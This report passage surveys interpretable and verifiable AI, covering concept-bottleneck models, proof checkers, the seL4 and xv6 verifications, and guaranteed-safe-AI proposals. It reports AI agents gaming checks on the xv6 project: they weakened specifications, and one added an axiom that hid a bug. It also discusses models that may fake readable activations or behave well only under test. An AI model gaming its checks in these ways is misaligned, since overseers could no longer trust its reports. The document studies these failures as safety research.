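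so every 10% cut in the loss would lower the tax by about 22%. Taken literally, a large enough concept model would need less compute than a plain one.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that, and they give a good reason to distrust the steeper slope. The concept library does not shrink with the model, so by their formula the module nearly triples the arithmetic per token in a model with 9 million parameters but adds only about 3% in one with 8 billion. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look faster than it is. A straight extrapolation of the concept models' results predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B and a more flexible curve predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

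Turning the offset into a compute ratio would also require the heights of the fitted curves ($A$ and $B$ in the earlier formula), but the team gives numbers only for the slopes. Of the extra compute the module requires, only the 3% of added arithmetic can be calculated. The rest depends on how much the module raises the loss. With an exponent of 0.060, making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes about 18% more compute, and making up for one that is 5% too high takes about 2.3 times as much compute.

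Ismail and colleagues offer some support for a small penalty. They compared models using an earlier version of the module with plain models at three sizes, and benchmark scores stayed close throughout training. They called the penalty a "fixed tax". Together, these results make it plausible that the module's tax is far below the 8 to 1,000 reported for sparse models, but all of them come from the company that sells the design. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights, so outsiders can check its benchmark scores and explanations, but checking the scaling claim would require training dozens of models again.

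### What gets past the labels

In Steerling-8B, information can bypass the concept "bottleneck". The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce, so the three parts always add up to $h$. Unless someone edits a concept, the output head receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module.

Training gives the concepts a real role. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped part of the remainder, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model could not depend on it. During much of pretraining, they also replaced the model's own labelled activations with the correct ones half the time.

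They also tested a true bottleneck by removing the remainder from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so the bottleneck removed almost half of the model's gain over guessing. The team kept the remainder.

That result fits poorly with the one from Ismail and colleagues, whose earlier module had no remainder and little apparent loss in performance. One possible reason is that the later module stores its unlabelled concepts in a compressed form, which reproduces $h$ less completely. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), adds that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The finished model therefore seems to rely mostly on its concepts, many of which have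 no label.

Steerling-8B has about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, three times as many as labelled ones. The company's main measure of how much the model uses its concepts counts both kinds together. Combined, they accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to token scores after the second stage of training. A model that predicted almost entirely through unlabelled concepts could do equally well on this measure.

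The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 2. The two groups of concepts would count for 83% of the total (10 of 12), even though they cancel out and leave only the remainder's 2. The 87.6% figure therefore does not show how much of a typical prediction the labelled concepts explain.

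A subtler problem is leakage, where a labelled concept carries information not covered by its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's calculated contribution would still be correct, but a reader would attribute it to sports alone. They address leakage by continuing to supply correct labels during training and penalising overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts.

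Their trials show how much the concept names depend on this supervision. They used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promoted. When they kept supplying correct labels half the time, the average rating rose to about 3.7. When they phased the labels out during pretraining, it stalled near 2.6. Both versions predicted text equally well, so a developer checking only the usual performance measures would not have noticed that the names fit less well in the second.

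Instruction tuning, which produces the model people would talk to, brought back some of the overlap between the two kinds of concept. The overlap measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86, although the names fitted slightly better than before. The penalty also covers only linear overlap. Madsen and colleagues reply that separate contributions require only linear independence, because the output head is linear. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a label could still be misleading.

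A short post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, goes further in its criticism and calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model will learn to produce activations that match the labels while making its decisions some other way. The post includes a request for expert opinions but no test.

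By design, each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces a token's score, so changing that contribution alone must change the score. The displayed concepts are therefore connected to the output, but this does not show that the model uses each concept in the way a person would expect from its name.

Steering experiments come closer to testing this. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added the vectors of chosen concepts to the network's internal layers and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2. Roughly a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active in the module, however strongly the team added them. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that training had not included such additions. The result supports the sceptics about this version of the model, which could recognise a concept in text without responding properly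 when someone added that concept's vector.

The team then trained the model to respond, and steering improved. The steered text expressed the chosen concept more strongly than text from the earlier version with the concept's name and description in its prompt (1.25 against 0.91), but it was less fluent (1.06 against 1.59). The combined scores were almost equal, so on this evidence, steering the model through its concepts works about as well as prompting it.

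### The network behind the concepts

Even perfect labels would make the 32 dense layers before the module no easier to interpret. If the model adds 17 and 25, an arithmetic concept might raise the score of every number without showing how the network reached 42. The labels also describe passages of text, so a deception label would mark passages that involve deception, which is different from detecting that the model is deceiving its user.

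Madsen and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the current library as a first version that mostly covers what documents are about, and suggest that future training could reward a model for using the right concepts in its decisions. That would give people more control, but it would also strengthen the LessWrong objection, because training would then directly reward the model for showing approved concepts.

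Steerling-8B can also list training passages related to its output. The system uses a second model's index of the corpus to find passages whose representations resemble the output's. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity and does not show that a passage caused the output.

### Dividing up the interior

Other researchers try to separate the network's internal work. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, start from the fact that attention and feed-forward blocks in an ordinary transformer all add their results to the same vector, where nobody can easily tell them apart. They split that vector into two:

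$$x = x_t + x_e$$

Attention blocks can change only $x_t$, which starts as a representation of the token. Feed-forward blocks can change only $x_e$, which starts at zero. Both can read the sum of $x_t$ and $x_e$.

The design also limits how attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, exchange information. In the strictest version, each head has its own portion of the vector, and the portions never mix, even in the feed-forward blocks. A looser version lets information pass between heads but uses only one number for each pair. With six heads, that makes a table of 36 numbers, which a person can read, while an unrestricted matrix for a vector of 516 numbers has about 266,000.

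Kerce and Fox trained models with up to 29 million parameters on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. Complete separation raised the loss by 7.9%, from 2.42 to 2.62. Separating only the attention heads raised it by 3.3%, so most of the increase came from also separating the feed-forward blocks. The 36-number table raised the loss by 2.5%.

Those percentages understate the gap from an ordinary transformer, which has one stream, because the baseline already had two. In another experiment, with a different vocabulary and less training, going from one stream to two raised the loss by about 3.5%. If the two effects simply combine, the limited-mixing model's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the fully separate model's is nearly 12% higher.

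Even small increases in loss take much more compute to offset. With the scaling exponent of 0.060 that Madsen and colleagues found for plain left-to-right models, offsetting a 2.5% increase takes about 1.5 times the compute, a 6% increase about 2.6 times, and a 12% increase more than 6 times. Kerce and Fox used very different data and models from theirs, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

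The two streams do take on different work. Deleting the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, while deleting the other stream raised it by 9.5%. Heads also became more distinct when there were more of them. This separation is a useful start, but researchers still have to find out what each part does.

Prototype models explain an output with examples instead of named concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training passages. This requires no prepared list of concepts, but readers have to look at the passages and work out what they have in common. PRISM and similar models are much smaller than Steerling-8B, so they provide little evidence of what a leading developer would give up by switching to such a design.

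Mixtures of experts are already modular, but their usual routing is tuned to spread the load evenly and does not tie an expert to a subject a person could name. The same expert may handle several unrelated patterns, and a subject may be spread over many experts. The experts also all write to the same vector, so their outputs mix, which Kerce and Fox tried to limit.

A developer could instead train each expert to hold a single concept, using labels like those behind Steerling-8B. That would work against the efficiency that experts are meant to provide, because some concepts appear in text far more often than others. The hardware for common concepts would be overloaded while the hardware for rare ones sat idle. Each expert would still be a dense network inside, and it could carry information beyond its label, as a concept in a concept bottleneck can.

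## What does pairing a language model with a symbolic checker buy, and where does it stop?

Sparse, concept-based and modular designs are meant to make the network itself easier to interpret, whereas the neurosymbolic arrangement checks each output. This works very well in mathematics and increasingly well in software, where people can state exactly what counts as correct. It reduces capability only slightly, but it gives no assurance about answers whose correctness nobody can define.

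### The propose-and-check loop

1. Someone states the theorem to prove, or the specification that a program must meet, in a formal language.
2. A language model writes a proof in the same language. If the task is to produce software, it may write the program too.
3. The checker, a small conventional program, confirms that every step follows from the assumptions or from earlier steps by a permitted rule.
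4. If a step fails, the checker reports which one, and the model tries again.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took great ingenuity, so the checker can be small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known systems of this kind.

Suppose the task is to prove that $x^2 < x$ for every real number $x$ below 1. The model argues that since $x < 1$, multiplying both sides by $x$ gives $x^2 < x$. This sounds right, and it works for $x = 1/2$. But for $x = -2$ it would mean that 4 is less than −2. The checker catches the mistake without trying any numbers, because its rule for multiplying an inequality has two conditions:

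$$a < b \ \text{ and } \ 0 < c \quad\Rightarrow\quad ac < bc$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are both $x$, and $b$ is 1. The model has supplied $x < 1$ but no proof that $0 < x$, so the checker rejects the step and reports what is missing. If someone adds $0 < x$ to the theorem's assumptions, the same argument passes.

Adding the assumption $x > 2$ would also make the checker accept the argument, since any number above 2 is positive. But no number is both below 1 and above 2, so the theorem would be true but apply to no numbers. A checker guarantees that the theorem is true as written, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted.

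### Machine-checked mathematics

Google DeepMind made the loop famous in 2024 with two systems. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines for a diagram, with a conventional program that deduced the consequences. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean and learned from those that Lean verified. That July, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scoring 28 out of 42 points.

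A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 on the 2025 problems without a checker or any other tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former Olympiad winners had to grade its proofs by hand. Grading is much harder for research mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

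Formal proof can take over much of that work. The start-up Axiom says its system has in some cases produced a complete machine-checked proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how, in August, an internal version of its Astra model solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. The model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated each one into Lean. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contain none. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 but, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, did not say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to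 solve.

Formalising and checking a proof can take much less time than finding it. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It said its model took about 88 hours to develop the argument and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

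OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

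OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long paper, but Lean would normally reject a proof that contained one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. He worries about the majority that have no Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

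### What verified software used to cost

A mathematical theorem may take a few lines to state, while the specification of an operating system can run to thousands. The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the developers' figures for 2009, when they first completed the proof. They had verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

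*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes 11 of those person-years to proving the kernel correct and another nine to improving the tools. Even excluding the work on tools, each person verified only about three lines of C per working day. The verification phase exposed 144 bugs in the C code beyond the 16 that earlier testing and use had found.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether such methods stop real attackers. At the start, professional hackers with six weeks and the full source code took control of a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced most of its software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors and ignored any message without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to break in.

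In the next round, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and gave the hackers full control of an unverified section running Linux. The hackers destroyed the camera software in that section but could not affect the flight controls. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter with a similar setup.

The team proved a few security properties of the whole system and used the verified kernel to contain unverified software. It did not prove all 80,000 lines correct in every respect, the standard the seL4 developers had aimed for with their kernel. Fisher and colleagues recommend this selective approach. They also advise writing code and proof together, because verifying existing code is harder.

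### How far AI has cut the price

Early language models could do only a small part of this work. GPT-4 proved 27% of the 340 theorems it attempted in *Selene*, a benchmark built from seL4's proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) cites this as the previous best result. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported success rates of up to 77.6% on seL4. Working with the system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by an average of 71%.

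Even so, *PROMISE* (2026) judged in April that such methods were still far from scaling to large projects. In July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that proving all of seL4 with an existing AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees alone, at $12.60 for each of 70,000 to 140,000 goals.

Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), have since verified a whole kernel for much less. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used Anthropic's Claude Code to write proofs about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. One theorem shows that when a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds for every possible timing of events across eight processor cores, and the system still behaves correctly after a power failure. The work uncovered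 11 bugs in xv6.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | 200,000 lines, by people | about 1.27 million lines, by AI agents |
| Human effort | about 11 person-years on the proof and 9 on tools | two researchers over 102 days, tools included |
| AI cost | none | under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers |

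Two people working for 102 days is less than one person-year, so at face value the human effort fell more than tenfold. AI explains only part of that drop, because verification tools also improved a great deal in the 17 years between the projects. The theorems also differ. The xv6 proof covers several cores running at once and a detailed hardware model, which the seL4 proof does not. But the seL4 team later proved that its kernel can stop one program from leaking information to another, which the xv6 proof does not cover.

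The $3,000 reflects flat-rate subscriptions, so it understates what the computing would cost at scale. The agents read 174 billion tokens, almost all of them stored from earlier requests. Even at an illustrative ten cents per million tokens, reading them would cost about $17,400.

The agents still needed human expertise. They were good at completing proofs once a function had a clear specification, but bad at inventing the abstractions that keep a large proof manageable. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers discarded its work and restarted with a more precise plan. The researchers typed about 160,000 words of prompts in all.

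Faster proof maintenance may matter more to a company whose software changes every week. The seL4 team once needed about a person-year to re-verify a change to less than 5% of its code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs for 26 new versions of xv6, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts.

Both the researchers and the agents worked with a kernel that nobody had designed for verification. If Fisher and colleagues are right, an agent that writes a program and its proof together should have an easier task. It would also have more influence over the specification, where mistakes are hardest to catch.

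### How an accepted proof can mislead

Rocq checked the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read them. They still had to make sure that the theorems meant what they intended, and the agents sometimes undermined this. Early in the project, agents changed function specifications to make the proofs easier. One agent altered the kernel and added an axiom (a statement that the checker accepts without proof), which covered up a bug the agent had not spotted.

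Another theorem was meant to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the system started with a fresh disk after every reboot. It therefore didn't show that files survive, much like the theorem about numbers both below 1 and above 2. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

The system now lists every axiom behind the main theorem, and the proofs of separate functions must fit together, which exposes many bad specifications. People must still trust about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor, together under 2% of the full development. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British programme on mathematical guarantees, Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, what people have to trust will continue to narrow to specifications and assumptions.

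Specifications and machine models can also be wrong. The seL4 project found about 150 bugs in its specification, according to NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked. The processor model used in the xv6 proof contained a bug, and tests against an emulator, a simulated processor and a real chip found 35 discrepancies with the researchers' model of the whole machine. Even a correct specification can require too little. The xv6 theorem restricts which outputs are allowed but does not require any output, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it.

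### Verifying an output and verifying a model

Write $V(s, y)$ for the checker's verdict on an output $y$, including its proof, against a specification $s$. If the checker is sound, then

$$V(s, y) = \text{accept} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y \text{ satisfies } s$$

The checker's guarantee does not depend on the network that produced the proof. It would be equally strong if the proof came from a student, a random-text generator or a model trying to deceive its users. Verifying the model itself would require a proof about every input in some set, which no number of accepted outputs can provide.

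This is why the design sacrifices so little capability. A developer can use the strongest dense model it has, so the extra compute for training is close to zero. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), for example, gives whole theorems to Claude Code, an everyday programming tool, without adapting it to proof. The extra work comes later, in writing specifications and repeatedly attempting proofs. Verified software can also run a little slower. Sending a message through seL4 takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel, but the safety pilot on Boeing's helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

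For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the outputs that go through the checker. The agents that worked on xv6 also edited files and ran commands, and Rocq's approval of a proof doesn't show that those actions were safe. An agent could write a valid proof and still do damage elsewhere on the same computer.

A symbolic checker can only check an output against a specification, and nobody can write one for fair summaries, sound medical advice or the harmless answers mentioned earlier. A developer can specify parts of these requirements, such as that every quotation in a summary must appear in the original document, but a summary made entirely of accurate quotations can still mislead.

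Even in mathematics, Lean can establish that a result follows from its assumptions, but not that it is new or worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### The neurosymbolic argument

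Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic components to reason reliably. In a 2025 essay, he claimed that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally proved him right, because such models increasingly depend on code interpreters and similar tools. A network can make mistakes when it multiplies two long numbers digit by digit, but it will get the exact answer if it writes a line of code and runs it. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a similar reason for the AI industry's interest in mathematics. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies think the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

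The Olympiad result counts against the stronger form of Marcus's claim, since OpenAI's model produced long, correct proofs with no symbolic help. The ten results of August 2026 also count against it, because Lean was used only after the model had found the arguments. Marcus has a better case on reliability, since the model behind the October release could produce hundreds of research papers and still get a sign wrong.

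Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as neurosymbolic. If a language model that calls an interpreter or a proof checker counts, the leading developers have already adopted the design and there is nothing left to switch to. If the term means building rules into the network's reasoning, the success of external tools is not evidence for it, because the systems behind the results above still depend on a large network to propose each step.

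## Can a world model and a verifier make a general AI system provably safe?

Nobody has yet proved a general AI system safe, and the main proposals offer weaker guarantees than the term "provably safe" suggests. Proving that an action such as opening a valve or ordering a strand of DNA is safe requires a world model, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Engineers can often write such a model for an aircraft or a power grid, but not yet for people, diseases or economies, all of which a general AI system would affect.

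### Three components and a bound

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this family of proposals its name and a common definition. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had each been working on a version of the idea. A guaranteed safe system combines a world model $M$, a safety specification $\varphi$ and a verifier, which checks that the system meets $\varphi$ according to $M$.

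The guarantee usually takes the form of a bound on the probability of harm:

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{the system violates } \varphi) \le \delta$$

The subscript means the verifier calculates this probability inside the world model. A proof that harm never happens is the special case $\delta = 0$. The definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that approaches the right answer as the verifier gets more computing time. The definition requires the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. Public deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

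Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide this much assurance. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Testers also struggle to rule out that a system behaves well only when it detects a test.

As with a proof checker, the AI itself can be as hard to interpret as any current model, so the cost lies in building the world model and specification and running the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to spread much of this cost over many systems by reusing specifications and verification methods, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for each new model. Such reuse is plausible for successive controllers of the same power grid, but less so for a general assistant that people keep putting to new uses.

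### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the specification forbids it to hit anyone standing in its path. According to the world model, the robot detects a person from at least 1 metre away, its brakes engage after 0.1 seconds, and they then slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The verifier adds the distance covered before braking to the distance covered during it:

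$$2 \times 0.1 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 \text{ metres}$$

The robot stops with 0.3 metres to spare, so the proof goes through.

Then someone mops the floor, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It now needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a dry floor.

The same thing happens to a probability. Suppose the sensors miss one person in a million, and the verifier certifies a collision risk of $\delta = 0.000001$ per encounter. If the floor is wet in one encounter in a thousand, the real risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the certified figure. In general, if the world model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$,

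$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \varepsilon$$

Once $\delta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, further work on the proof achieves almost nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a plan with many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will actually be safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The proof gives no guarantee for the other 63% of cases, though the plan may still be safe in them. The formula also assumes that the engineers know $\varepsilon$, and engineers who never thought of wet floors will probably set it too low.

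They can protect themselves with a more cautious model, in which the brakes may slow the robot by anything from 1 to 4 metres per second every second. The verifier will then reject 2 metres per second and accept nothing above about 1.3. The guarantee therefore reduces the robot's speed by a third, and more training compute would not recover that loss. If the model also allowed people to step out directly in front of the robot, no speed above zero would be provably safe.

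### Two kinds of world model

AI researchers also use "world model" for something quite different. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that AI should plan with a learned model of the world instead of predicting text. His kind of world model is a neural network trained on video and other observations. It turns the current scene into a vector $s_t$, takes a possible action $a_t$ and predicts the next vector:

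$$s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The system uses this network to predict the results of different sequences of actions, then chooses the one that best meets its objectives, which may include safety limits. Looking ahead could make an agent safer than one that simply acts. But the network's assumptions about the world are in $\theta$, which may consist of billions of unlabelled weights. Because a neural network is a mathematical function, someone could in principle prove a theorem about $f_\theta$, but nobody could tell from inspecting the weights whether they account for wet floors.

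On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 2, the system learns explicit models of cause and effect, and people check that it gives enough weight to established scientific models. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models, and level 4 requires a proof that the models are sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because a safety proof covers every possible world. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, the researchers suggest having language models write world models as programs that people can read, though making these accurate would be hard.

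People are the hardest part of most settings to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible, and that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They propose listing a range of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them. This is sound, but as with the cautious braking model, a wider range leaves the system with fewer permitted actions. Biology has a related problem. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous without detailed facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from incomplete data.

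Critics raised doubts of this kind before the framework existed. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics next changes. He also suspects that any provably safe general AI would need an infeasible amount of computing. The reply on physics is convincing, because existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But there are no comparably accurate theories for the social and biological parts of the world.

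Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. The first is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is an advantage as long as nobody mistakes the bound for a measurement of the actual risk. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The system's own knowledge might also be as unreadable as $\theta$.

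### Specifications that miss the harm

The robot could satisfy its specification while blocking a fire exit. Its designers would then add a rule about exits, and later another rule about something else they had missed.

A formal ban on harmful chatbot advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on the reader's health, finances or state of mind. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system searches for outputs that score well on it.

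Their replies work best for narrow jobs. A manufacturer can specify that a DNA synthesiser must never produce certain pathogens. A carmaker can forbid collisions without defining what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. Designers can also choose a rule stricter than necessary, and AI systems can suggest cases that a draft specification overlooks.

None of this yields a specification for a general assistant. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that it appears impossible to state formally how right behaviour differs from wrong without listing every case. Bengio also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, so one of the framework's supporters holds this view.

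### Proving something about a neural network

Some versions of the plan require a proof about the AI itself that covers every input in some range. The simplest common unit in a neural network outputs $\max(0, x)$, so it is either off or passes its input through. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $10^{90}$.

Verifiers avoid checking every case by tracking ranges. Suppose two units both compute $\max(0, x)$ for the same input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, can only show that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into four equal parts narrows this to between −0.25 and 0.25. Splitting every input this way takes four checks for one input, 1,024 for five and over a million for ten. Better tools use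 tighter bounds and more effective splits, but the bounds still tend to loosen with each layer.

In 2017, researchers proved several properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft made up of 45 networks with 300 units each. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is among the largest networks for which anyone has proved a formal property. The proof shows only that changing certain pixels in a particular photograph within a small range cannot change the label. Steerling-8B, a small language model by current standards, is nearly 60 times as large as VGG-16, and a similar proof about it would not show that its answers were harmless.

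Proponents have several ways around this limit. The verifier can check each action just before the system takes it, so nobody has to prove anything about all the actions the network might propose. If a check fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. Some systems need a backup because simply switching off the controller would be dangerous, as in a moving car.

Another route is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For a controller, this can be a function $V$ that assigns a number to each state of the system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If $V$ never increases as the system moves, and is higher at every unsafe state than at the starting state, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Ammann thinks small neural networks are promising as certificates for problems such as keeping a power grid stable, where a conventional proof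 may be infeasible. This approach still depends on a good world model, because $V$ only has to meet these conditions for the movements the model describes.

### Replacing the network with proved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and propose removing the neural network from the finished product. They think language models are too messy inside to verify, and expect that most powerful verified systems will not be neural networks. A network would first learn how to do a task. AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification.

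Special hardware would enforce the proof requirement. A graphics processor would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would accept only orders that came with one. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Provable safeguards could stop them at the design software, the data centre, the synthesiser or the drone. No AI, however intelligent, could pass such a check with a false claim of safety, because it could not prove a false theorem.

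An AI system could still attack whatever the theorem leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so this plan extends the proofs to sensors and chips. The plan also needs a global standard, because a single manufacturer selling unrestricted processors could undo much of the protection.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that all this would soon be technically feasible. They were largely right about proofs, as the AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel shows. There has been far less progress on extracting a model's abilities into ordinary code, and nobody has done it for a capable language model. A developer that adopted this design today would lose nearly all of its model's abilities because it could not extract them.

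### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed guaranteed safe AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as programme director, published the original plan in February 2024. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. It relied mainly on adapted versions of frontier models. Some would help experts write the world model and specification, others would search for proofs, and another would become a controller that was easy to verify.

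Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to answer a sceptical claim:

| Sceptical claim | Planned answer | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools that let experts without mathematical training write models and specifications | Expanded and fully funded |
| Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, that outperforms uncertified ones and copes better when things go wrong | Cancelled |
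| Nobody would use such systems | A working deployment in a critical setting, such as an electricity grid | Redirected to cybersecurity |

He also hoped to change how governments and developers estimated the research time and economic value of such a system. In an illustrative diagram, they believed it would take 30 years of research and have 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He suggested that after a successful programme, the real figures might be 10 years and 20%. If rivals came to believe that the work would take under 15 years and yield more than 5% along the way, they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees. These numbers came from a simple game-theoretic model, but they are evidence that even the programme's founder expected a large economic sacrifice at first.

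ARIA had planned to fund a single large machine-learning team but called off the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He considered a dedicated team much less useful now because he expected many of the capabilities it would have developed to arrive "soon by default" in ordinary frontier models. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen no team anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

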